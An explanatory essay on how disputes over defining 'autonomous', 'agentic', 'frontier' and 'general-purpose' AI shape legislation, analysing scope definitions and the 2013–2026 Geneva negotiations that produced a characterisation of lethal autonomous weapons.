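# How disputes over "autonomous", "agentic", "frontier" and "general-purpose" delay and reshape AI regulation

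## What a legal definition does and which words are disputed

Laws and treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on the people who build or use it, such as obtaining a licence, testing a product, reporting an accident or refraining from fielding a weapon. The scope definition sets out which machines and people those duties apply to. Lawmakers and diplomats have fought over its wording for years, often over the words "autonomous", "agentic", "general-purpose" and "frontier". One explanation for slow or weak AI rules is that nobody can agree what such words mean. A rival explanation is that parties dispute the words because they oppose the duties.

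In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom, where and from when. He also separates the term in the scope clause ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition of that term ("AI means..."). A legislature can keep the same term but change what the law covers by editing a definition or an annex, where fewer people look.

A law's duties apply only to what its definition covers. A company that dislikes a duty can therefore try to persuade lawmakers either to drop it or to narrow the definition. People who want the duty to reach further have a matching reason to widen the definition. So a dispute over a term is poor evidence, on its own, that anyone is confused about what the term means.

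A hypothetical city wants to license "autonomous" delivery robots. The licence would require operators to buy insurance and report collisions. One operator's robots steer themselves along the pavement while an employee in an office watches twenty of them on a screen and can stop any one. The definition of "autonomous" determines whether this operator must pay for insurance, although the risk to pedestrians is the same either way.

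### The four words

"Autonomous" describes a system that acts without human intervention. Autonomy comes in degrees, and legal texts differ on which actions matter and whose intervention counts.

"Agentic" is the newest of the four terms. It describes a system that pursues a goal over several steps, usually with software tools and little human direction between steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, has no legal definition of "agent". Singapore's governance framework has a working definition of agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), but it is circular because it refers to systems that plan across multiple steps "using AI agents".

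Despite the gap, legislators have proposed duties that depend on the term. CBS News, in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, reported a proposal by US senator Mark Warner for a federal registry of trusted AI agents, which would have to operate like fiduciaries. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. With prison or damages at stake, it makes sense that *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, treats the definition of agentic AI as the core of the legal analysis rather than a preliminary.

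The AI Act uses "general-purpose" for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. "Frontier" ordinarily means one of the most capable models of its time, but several US laws define it more narrowly, as a model trained with more than a set amount of computation. That threshold stays the same until someone amends it, even though each major release changes which models are frontier in the ordinary sense.

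### Six kinds of definition

Schuett sorts definitions by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. AI laws also set their scope by what the maker designed the system for, by numerical thresholds and by the type of company involved. The same delivery robot can fall inside or outside the law depending on which criterion the law uses.

| Kind | What decides coverage | For the invented city | In actual AI policy |
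|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | How the builder made it | Robots that steer by machine learning | The list of techniques annexed to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act |
| Design purpose | What the maker intended | Robots designed to travel without a driver | "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", in the AI Act |
| Capability | What it can do | Robots able to cross a street with no human command | The AI Act's "general-purpose AI model" |
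| Numerical proxy | A quantity that stands in for something harder to measure | Robots that share one supervisor with more than five others | The AI Act's presumption of "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 training operations |
| Use or effect | Where people use it, or what it does to others | Robots that carry goods on public pavements | San Francisco's ban on facial recognition in law enforcement |
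| Type of company | Who builds or runs it | Firms with more than a hundred robots | California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, on "large developers" |

Definitions based on capability, use or effect are functional. They depend on what a system can do or does, regardless of how it was built, its intended purpose or its cost. Whether functional definitions are harder to evade is an open question.

### What makes a definition good

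A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that the objective does cover. The same wording can have both faults. For example, "any machine that moves by itself" would be over-inclusive because it would require the city's licence for toy cars, while "any robot without a human supervisor" would be under-inclusive because it would exempt the twenty supervised robots.

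Schuett derives six criteria for legal definitions from EU and US law, two of which address these faults. A definition should not be over-inclusive, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, or under-inclusive, because a regulation should achieve its aim. It should also be precise and understandable, so that people can tell what the law requires of them. The EU principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine against vague statutes both rest on that idea. Under good legislative practice, officials should also be able to apply the definition with little effort (practicability), and it should survive technical change (flexibility).

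He then tests the term "AI" itself against the list, followed by three alternatives.

| Criterion | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
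| Flexible | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

Schuett points out that many published definitions describe AI as a system that achieves goals. Such a definition covers game-playing programs, which need no regulation, but leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals. To make a definition more precise and less over-inclusive, he recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). He does not dwell on the drawbacks of this approach. Each added element narrows what the law covers, which can make under-inclusion worse, and when every element must be present, a company can escape the law by removing any one of them.

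Schuett calls his verdicts subjective, and the good marks he gives capability also depend on which capability is being defined. His model case is the ability to manipulate physical objects, which a machine either has or lacks. Autonomy and generality are not so clear-cut. Schuett doubted that anyone could define general intelligence without vagueness, and suggested that lawmakers target narrower abilities that might lead to it. The disputed adjectives are thus the hard cases within capability, the category that scores best on flexibility.

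Courts already work with many vague legal terms, but Schuett argues that "AI" is much vaguer than most. He adds that a vague statute leaves judges with the same problem of defining the term, which is no easier for them to solve. He concedes that lawyers from common-law countries, where courts develop many definitions case by case, may see nothing wrong with leaving it to judges.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal commands by when their content is decided, a common approach in the economics of law. A rule, such as a limit of five robots per supervisor, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a requirement that supervision be adequate, gets its content afterwards, when a court or regulator judges what someone did. Rules typically take more work to write but less to follow and apply, because under a standard each company must guess what "adequate" will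 mean and each judge must work it out. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily learn what it requires.

Suppose a legal command costs F to write and a to apply in each of n cases, so its total cost is F + n × a. If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply, and a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply, the totals are equal when n = (100 − 20) / (5 − 1) = 20, and the rule is cheaper beyond twenty cases. The case for rules is therefore stronger for common, stable conduct than for AI, where there may be only a handful of frontier developers and a legislature may have to pay to rewrite the rule each time the technology outgrows its numerical threshold.

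In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how precise a law is from when its content is decided. A rule set in advance can be crude (a single weight limit) or intricate (forty categories of robot), and so can the test that a court applies after the fact. People who call a definition "vague" may want finer distinctions or an earlier answer, and these need different remedies. A longer definition will not help a company that needs to know today whether to buy insurance if the text still leaves the decision to a judge.

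### Delay, a changed law and an escaped law

A dispute over a definition can delay a law, change what it covers, or make it easy to evade. Demonstrating each effect requires different evidence, but people who say that definitions "block" regulation often conflate them.

Suppose the invented city's council sends its draft back four times because members cannot agree on "autonomous", and robots run unlicensed for two years. The minutes would record that work on the licence waited for the word, but not whether the word caused the delay. Members' reactions to a way round the dispute would be better evidence. If the chair proposes a plain list of covered robots and the operator's allies accept, the definition was the obstacle. If they find a fresh objection to the list, they were probably against the insurance all along. If a neighbouring city with the same opposition but no argument over words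 took just as long to pass its licence, the definition explains little. Both explanations can also be true. Opponents may dispute a word because it is a respectable way to stall, and under a procedure that requires consensus, that may be enough to block the licence.

The council might instead pass its law on time, but change the text in the final week to cover only robots that no human can stop remotely. The law would then exclude the operator's whole fleet. Researchers can detect this kind of change by comparing successive drafts and listing the products each would have covered. If the list stays the same when the wording changes, the dispute did not affect the law's scope. If the list shrinks, lobbying papers and negotiating records may show who asked for the change and which duty they hoped to avoid.

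Attempts to escape a legal definition become visible only once the law is in force. If a law covers robots "without human supervision", an operator might seat one employee in front of two hundred screens and claim that the robots are supervised, although the employee cannot intervene in time. This is gaming, which means changing a system, its description or its measurement to fall outside a definition while keeping the conduct the law was aimed at. Signs of gaming include products that cluster just below a threshold, features that are renamed but work the same way, and a register with far fewer entries than there are known operators. None of these signs is conclusive. An operator that hires enough supervisors to prevent collisions also falls outside the definition, but it has done what the city wanted. A short register may only mean that the drafters wrote a definition that missed the systems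 they intended to cover, and that no one tried to avoid it.

Reducing one effect can worsen another. A council tired of delay may agree on "adequate supervision" because each side expects to win the argument over its meaning later. The vote then happens sooner, but the rule may remain uncertain for years.

### The OECD's definition and its descendants

The four adjectives modify two nouns, "AI system" and "AI model". Most official definitions of these nouns derive from the definition of "AI system" that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted with its AI principles in 2019. Member countries approved the present version in November 2023. In paraphrase, it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual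 surroundings.

In its note on the revision, the OECD explains that objectives no longer have to be "human-defined" because a system such as ChatGPT acquires some of its objectives in training. It added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. The old text described systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which a reader could take to mean one system whose autonomy rises and falls. The new text makes clear that levels of autonomy vary between systems, but no version sets a threshold for autonomy. The OECD also gives a strategic reason for the update, which is to align with rule-making in the EU and Japan. The EU's 2024 Act adopted most of the wording but kept the older "designed to operate" phrase.

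Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced this lineage in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They searched three academic databases for papers in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After removing duplicates, they screened 896 papers and kept 37. Because these databases rarely include laws and standards, the team also reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. Across both searches, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

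In 2019, the OECD's experts adapted their scheme for defining AI from a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The OECD's work then influenced the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its text with the EU's draft in mind.

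Shared wording helps companies that sell in many countries, but it also spreads whatever is unclear in the original. Sun and colleagues find that the OECD's revisions made the word "model" less clear. In 2019 the OECD defined a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, and a separate component, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 it simplified its diagram and put "AI model" where the operational logic had been, but kept the written definition close to the old one. Its 2024 memorandum had to cover systems that contain no model in the 2019 sense, so it used the word more broadly, to mean at various points a component of a system, a representation, a mapping from inputs to outputs, a simulation of the world or a policy for choosing actions.

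The definition was unclear from the start about whether people could be part of an AI system. In the 2019 text, an AI system consists of sensors, operational logic and actuators, the parts that act on the world. A program that calculates credit scores has no actuator, so on a strict reading it is not an AI system. In the accompanying diagram, however, people could serve as sensors and actuators, which would make the bank clerk who approves or refuses the loan part of the system. Later texts tend to classify such cases as AI with a low level of autonomy. Whether people count as part of the system would also determine how autonomous the delivery robots are, because an employee who is part of the system cannot also be the outside human whose intervention makes it less autonomous.

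Sun and colleagues attribute the drift in these definitions to simplification and to changes in the technology. It did not arise from a fight over obligations, since the OECD's text is not binding and the organisation said that its definition deliberately leaves liability aside. Bargaining may still have played some part, because of the wish to match a European law then under negotiation. Problems arise when a binding law uses the same terms. The AI Act places one set of duties on providers of high-risk AI systems and another on providers of general-purpose AI models, so a company that modifies someone else's product needs to know whether it has changed a system or a model. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions,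 an AI agent is a system because it has memory and tools.

Their evidence is stronger on where the definitions came from than on harm. The database search covered only English-language papers, the corpus leans towards Europe, and copied definitions may have inflated the counts. Their case studies also show courts deciding cases without a settled boundary. In 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the explicit output was an inherent capability of the app's language model, which another company had built. The court looked at what the developers had done themselves, including their changes to the app's standing instructions, and held them responsible.

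The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) collects the features that existing definitions of AI agents mention most often and maps them onto the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system.

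## Thirteen years of talks on what an autonomous weapon is

Governments have argued longest over the word "autonomous" in talks on weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocols of this 1980 treaty restrict arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2013 the members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work since 2017.

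For years the Group produced documents without agreeing which weapons they were about. It adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 it concluded that states must comply with their obligations under international law throughout the life cycle of such weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Neither document created new law. At the end of 2023 the members gave the Group the harder task of agreeing by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument". They left the instrument's legal status open, so the Group had to draft the contents of a treaty that might never exist. The first element was a characterisation, the term used in Geneva for a working description that does not bind states as a legal definition would.

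The Group adopted a characterisation in September 2026. In November the same governments failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Because the two events came so close together, the talks are a good case for distinguishing disputes about definitions from those about duties.

### Three national definitions

Much of the Geneva vocabulary goes back to the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of 2012. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 revision shortened "human operator" to "operator" and otherwise kept the test. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. A weapon is only semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile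 that homes in on a chosen ship after launch therefore does not need this review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

China's position paper to the Group in April 2018 listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. It must be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would fall outside this description if it had an off switch or could attack only tanks, so rules based on it would leave unregulated practically every weapon that an army has or would want.

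In working papers to the Group, Russia has described an autonomous weapon as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions without any involvement of an operator. "Other than ordnance" excludes munitions, including drones that destroy their targets by crashing into them. "Without any involvement" excludes systems in which an operator plays any part, even if the machine chooses the target.

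The breadth of these definitions varies with their consequences. The American one is fairly wide, but it leads only to an internal review, which the department can decide in its own favour. In the same month as its paper, China said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Under its own definition, the ban would have placed almost no new limits on China, since humanitarian law already forbids weapons that strike without regard to their targets.

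### How the wording changed

From 2024 the Group worked on a "rolling text", which its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, rewrote after each round of comments. The characterisation of an autonomous weapon went through many versions. *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists three versions in four days of August 2024. The group's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revisions on 3 and 4 September 2025 and the Chair's "additional thoughts" a day later. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, reproduces a speech in which the Chair named the controversial points as existing defensive systems, the role of the operator and the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons.

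| Draft | How the parts connect | What the system does | Whose intervention counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "a human user" |
| 2025, before December | integrated combination | select and engage | a user |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | can "identify, select, and engage" | "a human operator" |
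| June 2026 | "functionally integrated" components | can identify, select and engage | "a human operating the system" |
| September 2026 | components "operating together" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "a human being operating the system" |

The earliest wording in the table comes from *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, a briefing by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. The Chair issued another draft in May 2025. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, lists the changes the Chair's team made in December 2025, which show how the characterisation read before. It no longer included "identify", still referred to the human as a "user", and contained a passage defining "lethal", which the team then deleted.

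The word "identify" narrowed the scope of the December 2025 draft more than any other. In November 2024 a weapon qualified if it identified or selected a target and then engaged it, but under the new draft it had to do all three. If a soldier spots a column of vehicles and leaves a drone to decide which one to hit, the drone selects and engages the target, but a government could argue that the soldier identified it. The Chair's team tried to limit this effect with a new sub-paragraph in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which keeps a weapon within the characterisation even when a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Acheson reports that some observers at a consultation in January 2026 thought this inadequate.

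Most of what outsiders know about the bargaining in the final week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, comes from transcripts such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech-recognition software produced them, so individual words may be wrong, and each carries a notice that it is not an official record. On the first morning, South Africa read out the June text and asked to add "positively" before "identify". Norway objected that a weapon unable to identify its targets reliably was even more concerning, and the extra word would have excluded it.

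Norway also called the June text a "marked step back", because of a new second sentence in sub-paragraph A. Under that sentence, a weapon is not covered when "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or group of targets. A planner at headquarters who picks the target the day before can therefore take the weapon outside the text, even if nobody intervenes after launch. Norway had already accepted "identify" as a cumulative condition, which it called a big concession, in return for the first sentence, on parameters. The second sentence undid part of what Norway had gained from that exchange.

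States divided differently over "functionally integrated". Article 36 had warned that "integrated combination" might cover only weapons that are a single physical unit. With "functionally" added, the phrase could cover a launcher, a sensor and a computer miles apart. Mexico, which wanted a treaty, and Russia, which did not, both valued the addition for this reason. The United States said the term "really doesn't work for us", and Israel feared it would include sources of information that are not part of the weapon.

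That afternoon the Chair replaced the phrase with components "that operate together", according to the United Nations transcript of the second meeting. Russia, Brazil and the United Kingdom accepted the replacement, and Israel called it a positive step the next morning. The wording itself had been the obstacle here, because governments on both sides of the treaty question relented once it was plainer.

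### Design, capability and death

States disagreed more deeply about lethality. The Group's mandate contains the word "lethal", but humanitarian law has no such category and also protects people from injury and civilian property from attack. Russia wanted the opening sentence to require "causing death to a person". India, Israel, South Korea and the United States asked for "with lethal force". Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the definition if a civilian lost a limb in an attack but survived. Pakistan and Norway pointed out that if the test were an actual death, nobody could classify a weapon until it had been fired.

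China went further and proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a device that mainly marks targets or lights up a battlefield but might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. China argued that without a reference to design, the characterisation would include equipment that nobody thinks of as a killing machine. India and Israel had asked for the milder "designed to". Israel said that weapons definitions are usually based on design because it reflects intended use, and that CCW protocols already contain such language.

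In reply, the Chair cited the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved an excellent anti-tank weapon. The CCW's own protocol on incendiary weapons raises a similar problem. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, and India acknowledged that this phrase had led to conflicting views. The usual example is white phosphorus, which burns flesh to the bone but can be described by armies as a smoke round. Norway added that most weapons are made to produce a physical effect and few specifically to kill human beings. A design test would therefore limit the text to anti-personnel systems. Intent is also hard to prove.

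The same disagreement then resurfaced over whether to use "can" or "to". The Chair's redraft had replaced "can", and now described components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland thought this might imply a reference to design and intent, and the United Kingdom also asked to restore "can". The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Israel preferred to keep "to" because it linked the components more clearly to the functions.

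In the text it adopted on 4 September, the Group settled the matter in favour of capability. Paragraph 25, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination "is capable of" performing the three functions "in a way that results in loss of life" and without intervention by a human operating the system. Russia and its allies on this point secured a mention of death in the opening sentence, in words closer to Russia's own than "lethal force" had been, while their opponents secured the qualifier "is capable of" before it.

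Which weapons the text covers depends on how those two phrases fit together, and the Chair read his interpretation into the record shortly before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. A weapon therefore needs only the ability to kill to be covered, whatever its designers' purpose or its main function. The Group "considered and did not adopt" proposals to make either one the test. He also linked the opening sentence to sub-paragraph B, which since December 2025 had kept a weapon within the text even when a particular use destroys only objects or causes only injury.

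A later negotiator who wants to revive the design test will have to explain why the Group rejected it. However, these understandings are the Chair's and are not in the text of paragraph 25, and their public version is another automatic transcript. No delegation contradicted him when he invited comments. Türkiye took the floor to record its own understandings of the rest of the report, including that the characterisation is merely descriptive.

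### Who has chosen the target

The exclusion in sub-paragraph A raised a problem that choosing between "design" and "capability" could not solve. If a commander orders a weapon to destroy tanks, and "tanks" counts as a group of targets that a human has determined, the text does not cover the weapon, even though the weapon itself selects which tanks to attack. Pakistan called a munition that searches a wide area for a category of objects the "paradigm case" of what the Group was supposed to address, and warned that the sub-paragraph's second sentence could undo its first.

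The Chair proposed to write "specific group of targets". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted "group of specific targets", to make clear that a human must have singled out each target. The Chair refused because a group of specific targets is just several specific targets, so the word "group" would add nothing. After long talks in the breaks, Norway explained how it had come to understand the Chair's wording. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has picked out each tank. Three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a group in this sense, and neither is the class of enemy vehicles.

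The Chair's closing understanding is close to Norway's. A group is specific if the personnel have determined it themselves, such as a particular formation. A system remains covered if they give it only a category or class and it decides which objects within that class to engage.

Brazil also worried that some munitions can be aimed at one specific target and then search for it for hours or days, while civilians move into the area. It proposed that the exclusion should apply only if the personnel had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. When the Chair shortened this to "and the moment of engagement" in his redraft, Singapore objected that the crew of a missile or torpedo cannot know the exact moment either. China made the same point about weapons set off by their victims, which have existed since the First World War.

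Delegates even disagreed about whether the phrase would bring more weapons into the text or let more out. Türkiye and Pakistan both read it as a second condition for excluding a weapon, which would keep more weapons in. Türkiye opposed it for that reason, while Pakistan was delighted. Nigeria, which wanted a broad characterisation, feared that the phrase would let more weapons out. Türkiye and Pakistan were right, because an extra condition on an exclusion can only shrink it. The text was hard to read, and Nigeria ended up opposing an amendment that served its own aims. The understandings that the Chair read out on the last day cover who chose the target but do not mention timing.

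### One munition under four definitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar signals this way. Suppose a crew launches such a munition, programmed to attack any radar of a certain type within a set area during the next four hours. The crew does not know where the radars are or whether there are any. It can call the munition off by radio, and the software does not learn during flight.

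| Definition | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 and 2023 | Yes | After activation the munition selects and engages a radar with no further human input |
| China's 2018 paper | No | The crew can stop it, it attacks only radars, and it does not learn |
| Russia's working papers | No | The munition is itself ordnance |
| Paragraph 25, September 2026 | Yes | It can perform all three functions and could kill the radar's crew; a type of radar is a class, not a specific group |

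Two of these answers reverse if the crew has located a particular radar and sends the munition after that one alone. The US directive then treats the munition as semi-autonomous, and the second sentence of sub-paragraph A suggests that the Geneva text excludes it, although the hardware is the same. Paragraph 25 therefore starts from a system's capabilities, but its exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. An inspector examining the munition in a warehouse could tell that it can attack autonomously, but not whether its next mission would count as an autonomous attack.

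China's proposal of August 2026 would have excluded the munition under either set of orders, because its makers designed it to destroy radars and the deaths of their operators are incidental to that purpose. The same reasoning could exclude weapons designed to destroy tanks, ships or artillery, since the deaths of their crews would also be incidental.

### Where the weapon ends

Replacing "functionally integrated" solved a diplomatic problem, but Sari argues that it created a legal one. The old wording suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording excluded the station. Under the new wording, the two may well be "operating together".

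The Chair had anticipated the objection, telling the Group on 31 August that the new words "ultimately" convey the same meaning and avoid a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers integrate a launcher and a missile deliberately, whereas in a modern network any of several sensors may spot a target, a second machine may confirm it and a third may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. What counts as the weapon would then change too, and nobody could determine it in advance.

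He also says the word "capable" adds to the difficulty. Read literally, it might make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because the sensor could supply one with data. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, and they might have to extend the review to equipment that is not a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether the Group intended this breadth, though he does not think it is necessarily a flaw.

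His point about shifting networks is the more persuasive of the two. Paragraph 25 requires the combination to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, so a sensor alone does not qualify. But it is still unclear where the combination ends, and the Chair's recorded understandings do not help settle this. The OECD's credit-scoring example raised the same question about whether the clerk is part of the system. In the military case, the answer determines which machines a legal adviser has to examine.

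Paragraph 25 does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer as long as the officer decides on the attack, because a human then intervenes between the selection and the strike. France said that a system with autonomy in only one part of the process is not covered, although humanitarian law still applies to its use. Australia understood the text to exclude even decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon. This reading is hard to reconcile with Sari's literal one, under which such software might be one of the components operating together, so two governments could accept paragraph 25 in good faith and disagree about whether it covers the same program.

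### The agreed text and the missing mandate

By the time the Group adopted its report, many governments wanted to turn it into a treaty. Forty-two states had made a joint statement at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them CCW members. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the characterisation "workable and principled" and the whole draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027.

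The CCW's Seventh Review Conference took up the decision in Geneva in November 2026. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

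The conference gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. It postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty.

For this stage of the talks, opposition to binding rules explains the outcome much better than disagreement about the definition. If the lack of a definition had held up a treaty, adopting the definition should have won over some opponents. The objections that Jurist reported in November concerned the legal form of the result and whether existing law is adequate, and neither depends on the meaning of "autonomous".

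The earlier stages support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Group adopted principles in 2019 and a report in 2023 without an agreed characterisation, so the lack of one did not prevent agreement on texts that imposed no new obligations. Several supporters of a treaty also said they did not need a precise definition before negotiating. Ireland called the search for a watertight definition at that stage "futile". Pakistan said that no arms control instrument in the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject, and Cuba warned against using the work on definitions to avoid negotiations.

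The definition took up time. The Group had its meeting room for thirty hours in the final week, and paragraph 25 occupied most of the first day, part of the second and some of the last. But the paragraphs on human control also needed separate evening talks, and duties were cut from the report while its scope survived. The December 2025 draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring weapons that they could not use lawfully. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair announced that he had removed a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The ICRC complained that the text also lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and that an earlier restriction to targets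 of a purely military nature had been removed.

Governments may have agreed on paragraph 25 only because it committed them to so little, which is a reason to be careful with the November test. The Chair repeatedly called it a working characterisation, and sub-paragraph C leaves room to change it and to exclude certain types of weapons later. Pakistan reassured the others that the paragraph "does not by itself prohibit anything". The agreement does not prove that the same states would accept the same words in a treaty. But if they reopened the text once duties were attached, that would be further evidence that the duties drive the dispute.

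The consensus rule let a few opposing states decide the outcome for everyone. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) made this complaint two years before the conference. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority suffices, states adopted a resolution on these weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). Russia voted against it. Voting for a resolution commits a government to far less than joining a treaty does, so the count overstates how many would sign one.

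Cluster munitions offer a better comparison, because states negotiated over the same weapon under two procedures. A group of willing governments began talks outside the CCW in February 2007 and adopted a treaty banning the weapons in May 2008, after arguing hard over which munitions the term covered. Inside the CCW, negotiations on a weaker protocol collapsed in 2011. Definitions were contested in both processes, so they cannot explain why only one succeeded. But the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty. Without the consensus rule, states might well have adopted a treaty on autonomous weapons by now, but the main military powers probably would not have joined it.

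Drafting the characterisation can plausibly account for part of the last three of the thirteen years, but not for the two that the Review Conference has just added. During those two years delegations will again bargain over scope, this time without knowing whether the result will bind them. A government that fears a treaty has good reason to treat each word as if it will be binding.

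## Leaving words vague to reach agreement

The Geneva Group argued over the scope of its text almost word by word. But to describe what people must do when they use an autonomous weapon, governments adopted wording in September 2026 that each could read in its own way. This is strategic ambiguity, in which parties leave wording open on purpose so that those who disagree can accept the same text.

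### How a vague text gets agreed

Diplomats call this technique constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger. The standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Governments disagreed about how much of the captured land Israel should give up. The English text calls for withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with no "the" before "territories". Israel reads this as some of the territories, while Arab governments read it as all of them and cite the French version, "des territoires", which can mean "from the territories". The Council passed the resolution unanimously, but the two sides still disagree about how much withdrawal it requires.

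Negotiators in other fields also use vague wording to reach agreement. When parties disagree about a duty, they adopt a phrase that each can read its own way so that the text can pass. The disagreement returns when somebody has to apply the phrase, but sometimes the time gained is very valuable. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait hold that there is one China, but does not say that it agrees. Washington and Beijing still read the sentence differently, but it helped make possible half a century of trade and diplomacy between them.

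In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that no definition can end the argument over certain words, such as "democracy" and "art". These words express approval and describe something with several parts, which people weigh differently, so each side has real reasons for its own usage. "Human control" fits this account well. Nobody in Geneva speaks against it, but its parts include knowledge of the target area, time to think and the ability to stop the weapon. A navy that must shoot down missiles within seconds will weigh these differently from a campaigner worried about drones over a city. If Gallie is right, states that wait for an agreed definition of control before concluding a treaty will never conclude one. But people can agree on specifics without a shared definition, as they do when they set an election date despite disagreeing about what democracy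 is.

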